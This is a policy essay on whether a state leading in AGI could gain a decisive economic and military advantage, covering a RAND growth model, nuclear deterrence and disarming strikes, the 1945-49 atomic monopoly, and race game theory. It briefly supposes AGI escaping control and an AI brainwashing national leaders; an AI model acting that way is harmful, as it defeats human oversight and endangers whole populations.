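Suppose a follower copies everything the leader does five years later. If the leader's economy grows at 3 percent a year, the leader is 16 percent richer than the follower (1.03 to the fifth power). If it grows at 30 percent, the leader is 3.7 times as rich. Both sides of the argument can therefore be partly right, because the income gap can become enormous even though the lag never lengthens. But a wider gap does not itself cause further widening. The gap stops growing when growth stops accelerating, and if the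 follower cut its lag to one year, the leader would be only 30 percent richer. A decisive economic advantage therefore requires more than a fixed lag.

### The RAND model

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by RAND economist Tobias Sytsma, models when a lead becomes self-reinforcing. Sytsma judges a lead by whether it keeps widening, whatever its size. A small lead may therefore be decisive if it grows by itself, while a large lead that shrinks every year is only a first-mover advantage.

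The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them:

- The technology gap is the difference in how productive each unit of labour is, whether human or AI. It shrinks as the follower copies, and grows as the leader learns from using AI on a large scale.
- The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses. It shrinks as the leader's market fills up and the follower imitates, and grows because better technology is worth using more widely.
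- The hardware gap covers chips, data centres and energy. It shrinks as the follower builds, and grows as the leader invests its extra income.
- The capital gap covers everything else that an economy invests in, such as buildings and ordinary machines.

Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms, so zero means parity and each additional 0.69 doubles the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. The income gap is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. If capital adjusts quickly and costs the same in both economies, the capital and income gaps each soon equal the sum of the technology and deployment gaps. Slow investment delays the widening of the income gap but cannot stop it while hardware is plentiful, because capital then has no effect on technology or deployment.

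Once the leader's initial head start is over, and if it has all the hardware it wants, only two equations matter:

- yearly change in the technology gap = β × deployment gap − a × technology gap
- yearly change in the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − b × deployment gap

Here a and b are the rates at which the technology and deployment gaps decay, β is the strength of learning from use, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use. A technology gap of 1 can sustain a deployment gap of ρ/b, which can in turn sustain a technology gap of βρ/(ab). If this is less than 1, meaning βρ is smaller than ab, the lead cannot sustain itself and fades. If it is more than 1, the lead grows with each round of feedback.

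### Three examples

Sytsma gives sets of parameters for several possible futures. In the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and leads decay quickly. In the "development flywheel", leads also decay quickly but use and technology strengthen each other a great deal. The "stable gap" is in between. Solving his equations with these numbers, for capital that adjusts fast, gives the following long-run results:

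| | Scaling wall | Stable gap | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decay rates (a and b) | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.15 and 0.15 | 0.2 and 0.2 |
| Feedbacks (β and ρ) | 0.05 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| a × b | 0.0625 | 0.0225 | 0.04 |
| β × ρ | 0.005 | 0.08 | 0.81 |
| Gap if hardware is plentiful | halves every 3.9 years | doubles every 5.2 years | doubles every year |
| Gap if hardware is scarce | halves every 3.1 years | halves every 32 years | doubles every 4.5 years |

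The gap closes with a scaling wall, because 0.005 is far below 0.0625. It widens with a flywheel, because 0.81 is about twenty times 0.04, even though technology leaks to the follower fairly fast and nothing like an intelligence explosion occurs.

Doubling the logarithmic gap each year squares the ratio between the two economies. A leader 1.3 times as rich as the follower would be 1.7 times as rich after a year, 2.9 times after two, 8 times after three and 67 times after four. No real economy could pull ahead this fast, and it would run out of chips first. Sytsma finds that runs that begin as a flywheel usually hit hardware limits.

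When hardware is scarce, the leader cannot use more AI than its chips can run. To widen its lead in use, it must earn more and spend the money on chips and data centres. If c is the rate at which a hardware lead decays and μ is the strength of reinvestment, the lead now grows when β × μ is greater than a × (c − μ). For the stable gap, these are 0.010 and 0.015, so a lead that would have widened with plentiful chips closes, but so slowly that a government would hardly notice. For the flywheel, they are 0.09 and 0.02, so the leader still pulls away. The shortage now helps protect its lead, because the poorer follower cannot afford to build as much.

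In the model, an intelligence explosion changes the sign of one number. The technology gap then widens on its own instead of decaying, because the leader uses its better AI to improve its AI faster than the follower can. This makes a × b negative, so any positive feedback, however small, is enough to cause divergence.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times. He gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and let capital adjust quickly or slowly. In every combination, about 20 percent of the runs converged. Depending on the combination, between 39 and 62 percent reached a hundredfold income gap within 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year.

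A longer head start made extreme outcomes more common. In the runs with fast capital, 46 percent reached the hundredfold gap with a three-month head start and 62 percent with a two-year one. But the length of the head start had almost no effect on how many runs converged. Even a two-year lead fades if the feedbacks are weak, while three months may be enough to produce an extreme gap if they are strong. The length of a country's lead is therefore less informative than most public discussion assumes.

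An intelligence explosion occurred in 96 percent of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap. Nearly all the others reached it through reinvestment of income in hardware, and only two runs out of 4,000 reached it through the flywheel alone.

Sytsma then tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. The strongest policy, which he calls full-stack denial, combines tight controls on advanced chips with measures that slow the leader's construction of new capacity. It averted the hundredfold gap in 11.5 percent of the cases with an intelligence explosion and 92.8 percent of the others. A milder strategy, keeping the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards and procurement rules, averted it in at most 0.8 and 19.3 percent of those cases, respectively. Strong denial worked more often if the follower began while the gap was still small, succeeding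 in about a quarter of explosion cases.

The contrast between 11.5 and 92.8 percent follows partly from how Sytsma defined the policy. He assumes that even the strongest denial lowers the technology gap's self-feedback by only 0.06. That feedback can be as high as 0.50, so it remains positive in most explosion cases. The 92.8 percent is also based on only about eighty runs. A follower can withhold only what it controls. The United States and its allies could withhold chips from China if China were ahead, but China has no comparable control over the chips that the United States would need to keep a lead.

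### Why the shares are not probabilities

Sytsma warns against treating these results as forecasts, so they don't mean there is a 50 percent chance that one country becomes a hundred times richer than its rival. The results depend on the ranges he chose for the parameters. He drew each parameter uniformly, so every value in its range was equally likely. The self-feedback of the technology gap ranges from −0.30 to 0.50, and values above zero produce an intelligence explosion. Those values make up five eighths of the range, so about 62.5 percent of the runs had an intelligence explosion simply because of where he set the limits.

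About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had an intelligence explosion, and 1,942 of those (78 percent) reached the hundredfold gap. Of the remaining 1,500 or so, only 82 (about 5 percent) reached it, and more than half converged. Someone who gave an intelligence explosion a one-in-five chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20 percent. The estimate therefore depends mostly on how likely an intelligence explosion is, which the economic model takes as given.

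The upper end of the range is also debatable. Sytsma derives 0.50 from estimates that automated research would make AI software improve about four times as fast. He assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up to itself. But a steady, faster rate of improvement would add the same amount to the logarithmic gap every year. In the model, the gap grows in proportion to its own size, so the leader's speed advantage must keep increasing too. Some accounts of an intelligence explosion predict this, but a constant fourfold speed-up does not imply it.

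"Divergent" is a broad category too. Between 16 and 38 percent of the runs diverged without reaching the hundredfold gap, and in these the leader was only about 30 percent richer on average after 20 years. That is a growth difference of 1.3 percentage points a year. A government would care about a gap that size, but there is no obvious reason it would be permanent, and two decades of better policy or luck could produce the same gap without AGI.

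### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, so that a shortage of people never limits output. He shows that dropping this assumption does not rule out a decisive economic advantage, but while people still do most of the work, additional AI adds less to output and any feedback through deployment is weaker. He found something similar in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential* (2025), which compares economies that use AI as a tool with economies that let AI agents work autonomously. If agents made up 90 percent or more of the research workforce, growth was at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045. Partial integration brought much smaller gains. A leader whose AGI could do most but not all jobs might be much closer to partial integration.

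The model also assumes that AGI stays under control, and it leaves out alliances. Both simplifications probably make the leader look stronger. A loss of control could destroy the leader's economy. Alliances might help either side, but Davidson's point about trading blocs suggests that they matter most to a follower, which could pool its factories and markets with those of other countries that feared the same leader. A leader with many allies could do the same, and the United States currently has more rich allies than China.

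Sytsma simplifies in the follower's favour by letting the leader's outside advantages fade after at most two years, while America's advantage in chips may last another decade. Suppose better chips added 0.1 to the technology gap every year and the gap decayed at a rate of 0.25. The gap would settle at 0.1 ÷ 0.25 = 0.4, where the yearly gain equals the decay, and the leader's technology would stay about 1.5 times as productive as the follower's for as long as its chips were better.

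The gap between the best public American and Chinese AI models, measured in points on Epoch's capability index, has hardly changed recently, although American progress accelerated. If a strong intelligence explosion were confined to the leader, the gap should have widened. This evidence is inconclusive because it leaves out the companies' internal models.

### How quickly AI is spreading

Outsiders should be able to observe the deployment gap more easily than any other part of the model. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 17.8 percent of the world's working-age people used AI in the first quarter of 2026, up from 16.3 percent in the previous quarter. At that pace, half of them would be using it in a little over five years, which is faster than in Ding's cases, where adoption took decades.

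The United States has the strongest models but ranked only 21st in the share of people who use AI, with 31.3 percent, while the United Arab Emirates led with 70.1 percent. This fits Ding's distinction between invention and adoption, and it counts against the idea that a technological lead automatically becomes a lead in use, the link that Sytsma calls ρ. But Microsoft found that use was growing nearly twice as fast in richer countries as in poorer ones, so the spread of AI does not necessarily narrow the gaps between countries.

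These numbers show how many people used an AI website or app at all, which is a much simpler measure than economic deployment. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) explains that Microsoft estimates them from anonymised data from its own platforms. Someone who asked a chatbot for a recipe counts as much as an engineer who runs a team of agents all day. Coverage is thin in parts of China, so the comparison with China, which matters most, is among the least certain. Victor Seow, a historian at Harvard, warned in the roundtable on Ding's book that governments' measures of successful adoption depend on who is measuring and why.

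The number of users might stop mattering after AGI, because a company could run a million AI agents without gaining any new customers. The number of chips would then limit deployment. For the same reason, the leading state might deploy AGI in its laboratories and data centres long before most of its firms had changed how they work. The gap in AI research could then widen while the gap in ordinary productivity hardly changed.

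Forecasts of growth differ even more than measures of adoption. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports predictions that AI will add anything from 0.1 to 30 percent to annual growth over the next decade. Sytsma's hundredfold gap would require one country to grow 26 percentage points a year faster than the other for twenty years. Only forecasts near the top of the range come close to that, and even then the follower would have to miss nearly all of the gain.

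### Factories, chips and power stations

Physical limits are the main reason to doubt that the fastest scenarios will happen on schedule. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to the idea that AI could bring explosive growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It still concluded that high confidence in the idea was unwarranted, and its open questions included physical bottlenecks in production, regulation and the speed of automation.

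Sytsma collects construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre, which are long compared with the leads people argue about. A leader with a six-month advantage could not complete even one cycle of earning more, building more and learning more before the follower also had AGI. The leader could get chips sooner by outbidding others for what existing factories make, and AGI might shorten construction. But this cycle of investing in hardware is slow, so it can make a lead decisive only if something else, such as an existing advantage in chips or an explosion in software progress, keeps the leader ahead for years.

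Money also limits the loop. Sytsma lets the share of national income that goes into AI infrastructure vary between 0.3 and 10 percent. The low end is close to actual spending, since companies worldwide spent about $410 billion a year on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, or 0.4 percent of world output. He describes the high end as a wartime mobilisation.

The model represents hardware with a single number, so it leaves out a difference between the two countries most likely to lead. The United States leads in AI chips, while China leads in electricity and has more of the industry needed to produce robots. If chips remain the tightest limit, an American lead would be easier to extend than a Chinese one. If chips became plentiful and electricity or manufacturing ran short, China could use AGI on a larger scale than the United States even if it developed AGI second. This is one way the history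 Ding describes could repeat itself, although the decisive resources would be power stations and factories rather than the engineers he emphasises.

All these limits affect how long a follower has to respond. In Sytsma's runs with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years to open on average, and it took longer in the runs without one. With a lead that large, a leader that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would be spending ten times the follower's entire yearly output. Sytsma leaves open whether that much wealth would let the leader coerce its rival, which would have had years to watch the gap widen and would still have its nuclear weapons.

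## Whether the leader could defeat a nuclear-armed rival

The argument that AGI would bring dominance assumes that the leader could overcome even nuclear-armed states. The main reason to doubt this is the secure second strike, meaning nuclear forces that can still destroy several of the leader's cities after a surprise attack. The leader might be far richer and better armed than a country with such forces, with more advanced robots and software, and still decide that conquering it isn't worth losing those cities.

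James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, makes this case in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, about 2 percent of China's, and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, a country like this would have needed a powerful ally to survive an attack by a major power. Now any invader would risk losing cities. Fearon compares great-power wars before 1945 to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. He compares crises between nuclear states to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore win if it cares more about the outcome.

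Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, took a similar view in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and publishes research on global problems, Winter-Levy pointed out that the American economy is about fifteen times the size of Russia's, yet Washington has limited leverage over anything Moscow considers vital.

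Deterrence is much weaker when less is at stake. Fearon accepts that a leader could use AGI to defeat a country without nuclear weapons, or to seize territory that a nuclear rival does not consider vital. If China led, for example, better targeting could help it disable American forces in the western Pacific early in an attack on Taiwan. That would be a catastrophe for Taiwan and a serious defeat for Washington, even if no American city were in danger.

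### How reliable a disarming attack would have to be

Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe three ways to defeat a rival's second strike. The leader could destroy the rival's weapons, disable the networks that carry the order to fire, or build defences that stop the missiles. It would probably combine them, so that each method dealt with what the others missed.

The combination would have to be almost perfect, because a single missile submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose the leader has the same chance of stopping each weapon, and each outcome is independent of the others. The chance of stopping all of them is then:

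| Chance of stopping each weapon | 10 weapons | 100 weapons | 200 weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0.004% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 82% |

In practice the outcomes would be linked, because a shared sensor network might find every weapon or could fail and ruin the whole attack. The leader could not test the complete system against a real enemy beforehand. Fearon doubts that even AGI could estimate the chance of success for an attack with thousands of uncertain steps. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that gave the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with 100 percent certainty.

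### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

To destroy a rival's hidden weapons, the leader would have to find every submarine on patrol and every missile launcher on the road, track them all, and hit them within minutes of one another. Submarines are the hardest to find because seawater blocks radar, the ocean is noisy, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other.

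AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes in detail how this might work. Radar satellites would search for the slight wakes that moving submarines leave on the surface, and satellites with lasers could detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow each submarine. The radar satellites would also search for mobile launchers on land.

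The follower could respond at every step. Its navy could jam sensors, sabotage those in contested waters, or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Crews can hide launchers in tunnels and under bridges, and bombers can stay in the air. Fearon passes on a colleague's suggestion that if submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, countries could put missile submarines in large lakes such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy navies cannot go.

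Building the search system would take years. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a suitable radar constellation in 2028, and Pimpale expects AI to make such projects much cheaper by the mid-2030s. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least another 20 years. Even on Pimpale's schedule, a lead of a few months would be far too short to build the system unless AGI greatly sped up construction as well as design.

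The difficulty also depends on which country leads. American submarines have direct access to the open ocean from two long coasts, so China would have to search an enormous area. Chinese submarines generally stay closer to home, but China can protect them there, and the United States would also have to find China's road-mobile launchers. The United States has no such launchers, because Americans would not accept nuclear missiles on their highways. Britain would suffer most from a breakthrough in tracking submarines, because all its nuclear weapons are on them.

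The Cold War provides a precedent for a temporary breakthrough. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. The United States still did not attempt a disarming strike, which would also have required destroying the Soviet Union's land-based missiles and bombers.

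### Missile defence without leaks

A perfect missile shield would protect the leader even from follower weapons it had failed to find. Pimpale imagines tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. The United States abandoned this idea after the Cold War because of its cost, but has revived it in the Golden Dome programme.

His argument is mainly economic. If a missile costs $1 million and stopping it costs $10 million, the attacker can afford to overwhelm the defence. If AI cut the cost of stopping a missile to $100,000, the defender could easily keep up, while a follower without comparable AI would still pay $1 million for each missile.

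That example requires costs to fall a hundredfold. Pimpale forecasts only about a tenfold fall, which would make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. Even a tenfold fall may be optimistic. If AI did all the research and administration for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three, because that work accounts for about half of spending at one of the two rocket companies he examines and about 70 percent at the other. The rest of the saving would have to come from production, where he expects cheaper components and less engineering labour.

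Decoys are also much cheaper than missiles, and an interceptor has to deal with both. Fearon adds that hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and that a nuclear bomb does not have to arrive by missile. A state could smuggle one into the leader's country, much as criminals smuggle drugs, or send it into a port on an underwater drone. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences cannot stop, and concern about American missile defence was apparently part of the reason.

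Tens of thousands of interceptors would take years to build and launch, and the follower could watch them going up. It would therefore have time to respond, though a poorer follower might struggle to pay for all the necessary countermeasures.

### Disabling the order to fire

A cyberattack needs no satellites or factories, so it suits a short lead best. The leader would have to get into the systems that detect an attack, carry the order to retaliate or control the weapons, and then make enough of those systems fail at once. Even if AI wrote the software in weeks, planting it undetected in several separate military networks would probably take longer.

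The usual defence against cyberattack is an air gap, which keeps a system physically disconnected from other networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, writes that AGI would have no reliable way around one. Air gaps sometimes fail. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, got into a plant that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick. But breaking into one plant is much easier than disabling an entire nuclear arsenal.

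States also have low-tech alternatives, such as printing codes on paper, giving commanders instructions in advance, or loading target information into missiles before launch. British submarines carry handwritten letters from the prime minister that tell the captain what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The letters are kept in a safe on board, so hackers cannot alter them.

Fearon points out that disabling a command network would probably be temporary, so the leader would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the network recovered. Pimpale is much more worried, but he also thinks outright hacking of a launch-on-warning system is unlikely. He expects flaws discovered by AI to confuse or delay such systems, or to make their operators less confident in them. Those effects could help an attack succeed but would be a poor reason to risk one.

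### What superintelligence would change

Aschenbrenner, like Hendrycks and his co-authors, expected advanced AI to overcome these obstacles by finding the hidden weapons or building a near-perfect defence. They disagree with Fearon mostly over how to reason about an intelligence that nobody has encountered.

Fearon uses "AGI" to include superintelligence, and tries to identify things that no intelligence could do. Even a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics. It could not know in advance which of two plans a general would choose by tossing a coin in private. It also could not forecast the outcome of a war that depended on countless small events, or field a new weapon before factories and soldiers had done the necessary work. Fearon cites the RAND analyst Edward Geist, who argues that combining sensor data well enough for a disarming strike may be computationally impossible.

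Fearon argues that if people can assume AGI has any power physics allows, nothing could protect against it. The rational policy would then be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such a weapon. He has no answer to an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in that case.

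Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, take the opposite view and expect superintelligence to have powers traditionally attributed to gods. Rendall and colleagues add that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a reasonable warning against relying on any list of countermeasures. But it also undermines confident predictions that superintelligence would disarm a rival, since people who cannot foresee its plans would also struggle to predict which of them would fail.

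A more practical weakness in Fearon's argument is that a follower needs years to build new submarines, and an intelligence explosion might not leave it that long. Lalwani says that such a fast transition "could really change the calculus". A government can, however, send its existing submarines to sea, disperse its launchers and put bombers in the air within days. Fearon's argument is therefore strong if the leader has AGI and a six-month lead, but much weaker if the leader has had superintelligence for years while its rival has had none.

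### Wonder weapons and the cryptography findings

RAND's Jim Mitre and Joel Predd include a sudden, decisive "wonder weapon" among five hard problems that AGI could create for national security. Their example is a system so good at finding and exploiting flaws in an enemy's computer defences that the enemy could not retaliate with a cyberattack of its own. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) described this to the US Senate as a "splendid first cyber strike". The victim might still have its nuclear weapons, however. Mitre advises the US government to look for routes to such a weapon and to plan for China getting ahead.

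The closest real case became public in the first week of December 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies reported them to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public, but would not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries.

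In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had already described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected systems in use. On November 30, the company published a theoretical attack on two new standards that governments are adopting to protect against quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the attack impractical but said it was now "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the standards in the long run. The weaknesses in the December statement are different and do not affect the new standards.

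On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of American national security systems to switch to the new standards faster. That same day, it joined two other agencies in saying there was no "immediate and widespread threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the messages confused even cybersecurity experts, and that Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged.

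This case supports part of the wonder-weapon argument. AI at private companies found a militarily valuable secret without a new factory or any other sign that a rival could see from outside. A government that had kept the secret might have read other countries' communications for years. Some of the damage would also be irreversible, because anyone can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once a method exists. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting data for this purpose (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

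Nothing in the public record suggests that these findings would disarm a nuclear power, or even let anyone read its launch orders. Two companies made such discoveries independently, so any advantage one had over the other was probably brief. The United States also relies on the same encryption as everyone else. To protect its own banks and networks, it would have to tell so many people to change their systems that its rivals would learn something was wrong.

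Chinese AI models can help find encryption flaws too. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) reports that researchers in Finland and China compiled 556 security findings about proposed Chinese standards. Chinese AI models helped with 63 of these, including 25 critical ones. The proposals are experimental, and flaws in a new design are probably easier to find than flaws in encryption that experts have attacked for decades. So China may still be well behind, but it is working on the same problems.

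The slow repair is the most worrying part. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, and an order earlier in 2026 moved the US government's deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. Countermeasures exist, as Fearon says, but this one could take several times longer than a six-month lead. An economy that depends on online payments can't avoid the problem by using paper codes, as a nuclear command system can.

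### The American atomic monopoly

The four years when only the United States had atomic bombs are the best historical test of what a state can gain from a weapon its rival lacks.

The American nuclear monopoly was less powerful than it sounds. The historian David Alan Rosenberg found that the United States had only two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, thirteen in mid-1947 and fifty in mid-1948. Teams of specialists needed about two days to assemble each bomb, and only about thirty aircraft could carry them. By the end of 1949 the United States had roughly 200 bombs, but the Soviet Union had already tested its own.

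The American government hoped the atomic bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, went to a conference in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to strengthen his position. Vyacheslav Molotov, his Soviet counterpart, joked about the bomb and conceded nothing. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international agency would control atomic energy and the Americans would give up their bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to accept inspections and give up its own project first, and it refused.

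During the Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948, President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, although these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted another ten months, until an airlift defeated it. The bomb may still have made Stalin more careful, since his forces never shot down the transport planes. But it did not stop communists from taking power in Czechoslovakia or make the Soviet Union leave eastern Europe.

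Some Americans wanted to attack before the monopoly ended. In early 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons. The government had practical reasons to reject preventive war. It did not know where all the Soviet nuclear plants were, it had demobilised most of its army, and Soviet troops could have overrun much of western Europe. In May 1949 a military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that dropping 133 bombs on 70 Soviet cities would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent without forcing a surrender. There were also moral and political objections, and in 1950 Truman publicly called preventive war "the weapon of dictators".

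American leaders also thought they had more time. On September 20, 1949, three weeks after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb, the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviets would most probably have one in mid-1953.

Stalin responded to the American nuclear monopoly by racing to build his own bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima he put Lavrentiy Beria, his secret police chief, in charge of a crash programme with almost unlimited resources. In public, Soviet officials played down the bomb's importance to avoid seeming easy to intimidate. Until it had a bomb, Moscow could use its large army in eastern Europe to make threats in return.

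Spying helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without this help, so espionage probably saved two or three years at most. A shortage of uranium, which spies could not supply, held up the Soviet programme at first.

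The atomic monopoly is similar to an AGI lead in several ways. A new invention took years to become a usable military force, the leader overestimated how long it would be alone, and the follower raced to catch up instead of giving in. But there are also large differences:

| | Atomic monopoly | Lead in AGI | Whom the difference helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Four years | Probably months at the present gap | Follower |
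| Multiplication | Fifty bombs after three years | Many copies at once, as far as chips allow | Leader |
| Rival's retaliation | Could invade western Europe but hardly reach American cities | China or the United States could destroy the other's cities | Follower |
| What spies could steal | A design that still needed uranium and factories | The finished model, which still needs chips to run | Follower |
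| Secrecy | Hiroshima revealed the weapon to everyone | The leader might conceal its AGI | Leader |

The most important difference is the risk of retaliation. Truman's advisers worried about losing western Europe, but a leading state that attacked China or the United States today would also risk losing its own capital. But a state whose AGI could design better weapons and find hidden submarines, which atomic bombs could not do, might benefit far more from a four-year monopoly than the United States did. The precedent is therefore weak evidence about a long lead in superintelligence, though it does suggest that a brief monopoly would be hard to use.

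Weisiger doubts that even a reliable nuclear monopoly would bring political control. Nuclear powers have often struggled against countries without nuclear weapons, and overwhelming military strength did not let the United States impose the governments it wanted in Afghanistan and Iraq. This is a good argument that occupation would be difficult, but a state that could destroy its rival without suffering retaliation might be able to coerce it with threats instead.

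### Fear of an attack that would fail

Fear of a disarming strike could cause a war even if such a strike were impossible. Karl Mueller, in the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, regardless of what it can actually do. A follower that thought it was about to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's AI programme, or use its nuclear weapons in a crisis while it still had them.

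The belief that the leader could defeat a nuclear-armed rival could spread well before anyone built the necessary satellites or interceptors. Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that AI systems able to find submarines reliably could weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate. Pimpale expects worried governments to build more weapons, allow themselves less time to decide, and rely more on launching missiles as soon as their sensors report an attack. *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025), which summarises Winter-Levy and Lalwani's analysis, adds that a state afraid for its command systems might reduce the number of steps needed to order a counterattack, or even let a machine start one. Rendall and colleagues see the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions.

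Each of these measures protects the follower against a surprise attack but makes an accidental war more likely. If sensors wrongly report incoming missiles, a government that has given itself ten minutes to respond has little chance to discover the mistake. When the follower disperses its launchers and puts its forces on alert, the leader may not be able to tell whether it is taking precautions or preparing to attack. Fearon thinks nuclear war is more likely to result from this mutual fear in a crisis than from a planned disarming strike.

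Fears that a state could disarm a nuclear-armed rival predate modern AI. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* notes that two leading scholars warned in 2006, and again in 2023, that the age of mutually assured destruction was ending. No nuclear state attempted a disarming strike between the two warnings, but Russia developed new weapons to get around American defences.

A leader would need to be almost certain of success before it attacked, while a follower might put its missiles on high alert on a mere suspicion. The leader would also find it hard to reassure the follower. To prove that it could not track the follower's submarines, it would have to reveal what its sensors can detect, which would show the follower how to hide from them.

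## How fear of a rival being first changes the race

Long before anyone has AGI, governments and companies must decide how fast to develop it and how much care to take. They know little about a rival's progress and even less about its intentions. A government that thinks being second would be dangerous may accept risks it would otherwise refuse, and its rival may then do the same.

Fear of a rival being first can create what political scientists call a security dilemma. Robert Jervis, who gave the best-known account in 1978, observed that when one state takes steps to protect itself, others often feel less safe, especially if they cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. They respond in kind, and everyone can end up less secure. Defensive and offensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds flaws in a country's own software can also find them in a rival's.

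Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built an early model of the problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how many precautions to take, knowing that precautions will slow it down. The fewer precautions the winner takes, the more likely a disaster is. The danger can rise with the number of teams and with how much they dislike losing to one another. Surprisingly, it also rises when the teams know how capable they all are, because a leading team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to drop precautions. The model assumes that everyone is competing, so it does not explain when a state would choose to race.

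### The RAND game

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, address that choice with a game for two states. Each state picks either a cautious pace or an accelerated one that takes resources away from managing risk. They choose at the same time, and exactly one of them gets AGI first. The game needs only four numbers:

- A is the payoff to the state that has AGI first.
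- B is the payoff to the other state, which can still adopt the technology later.
- c is the cost of haste, such as an accident, misuse or a war. Both states pay it if either one races.
- x is the chance that a cautious state will be first when its rival races. It is less than one half.

If both states choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first and expects 0.5A + 0.5B, minus c if both race. A state that races alone expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Compared with mutual caution, it gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better odds of being first but loses c.

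Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. The gain from better odds is then 0.2 × 60 = 12, and a state can expect the following payoffs:

| What the two states do | Expected payoff | If c = 10 | If c = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are cautious | 0.5A + 0.5B | 70 | 70 |
| It races and its rival is cautious | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 72 | 67 |
| It is cautious and its rival races | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 48 | 43 |
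| Both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 60 | 55 |

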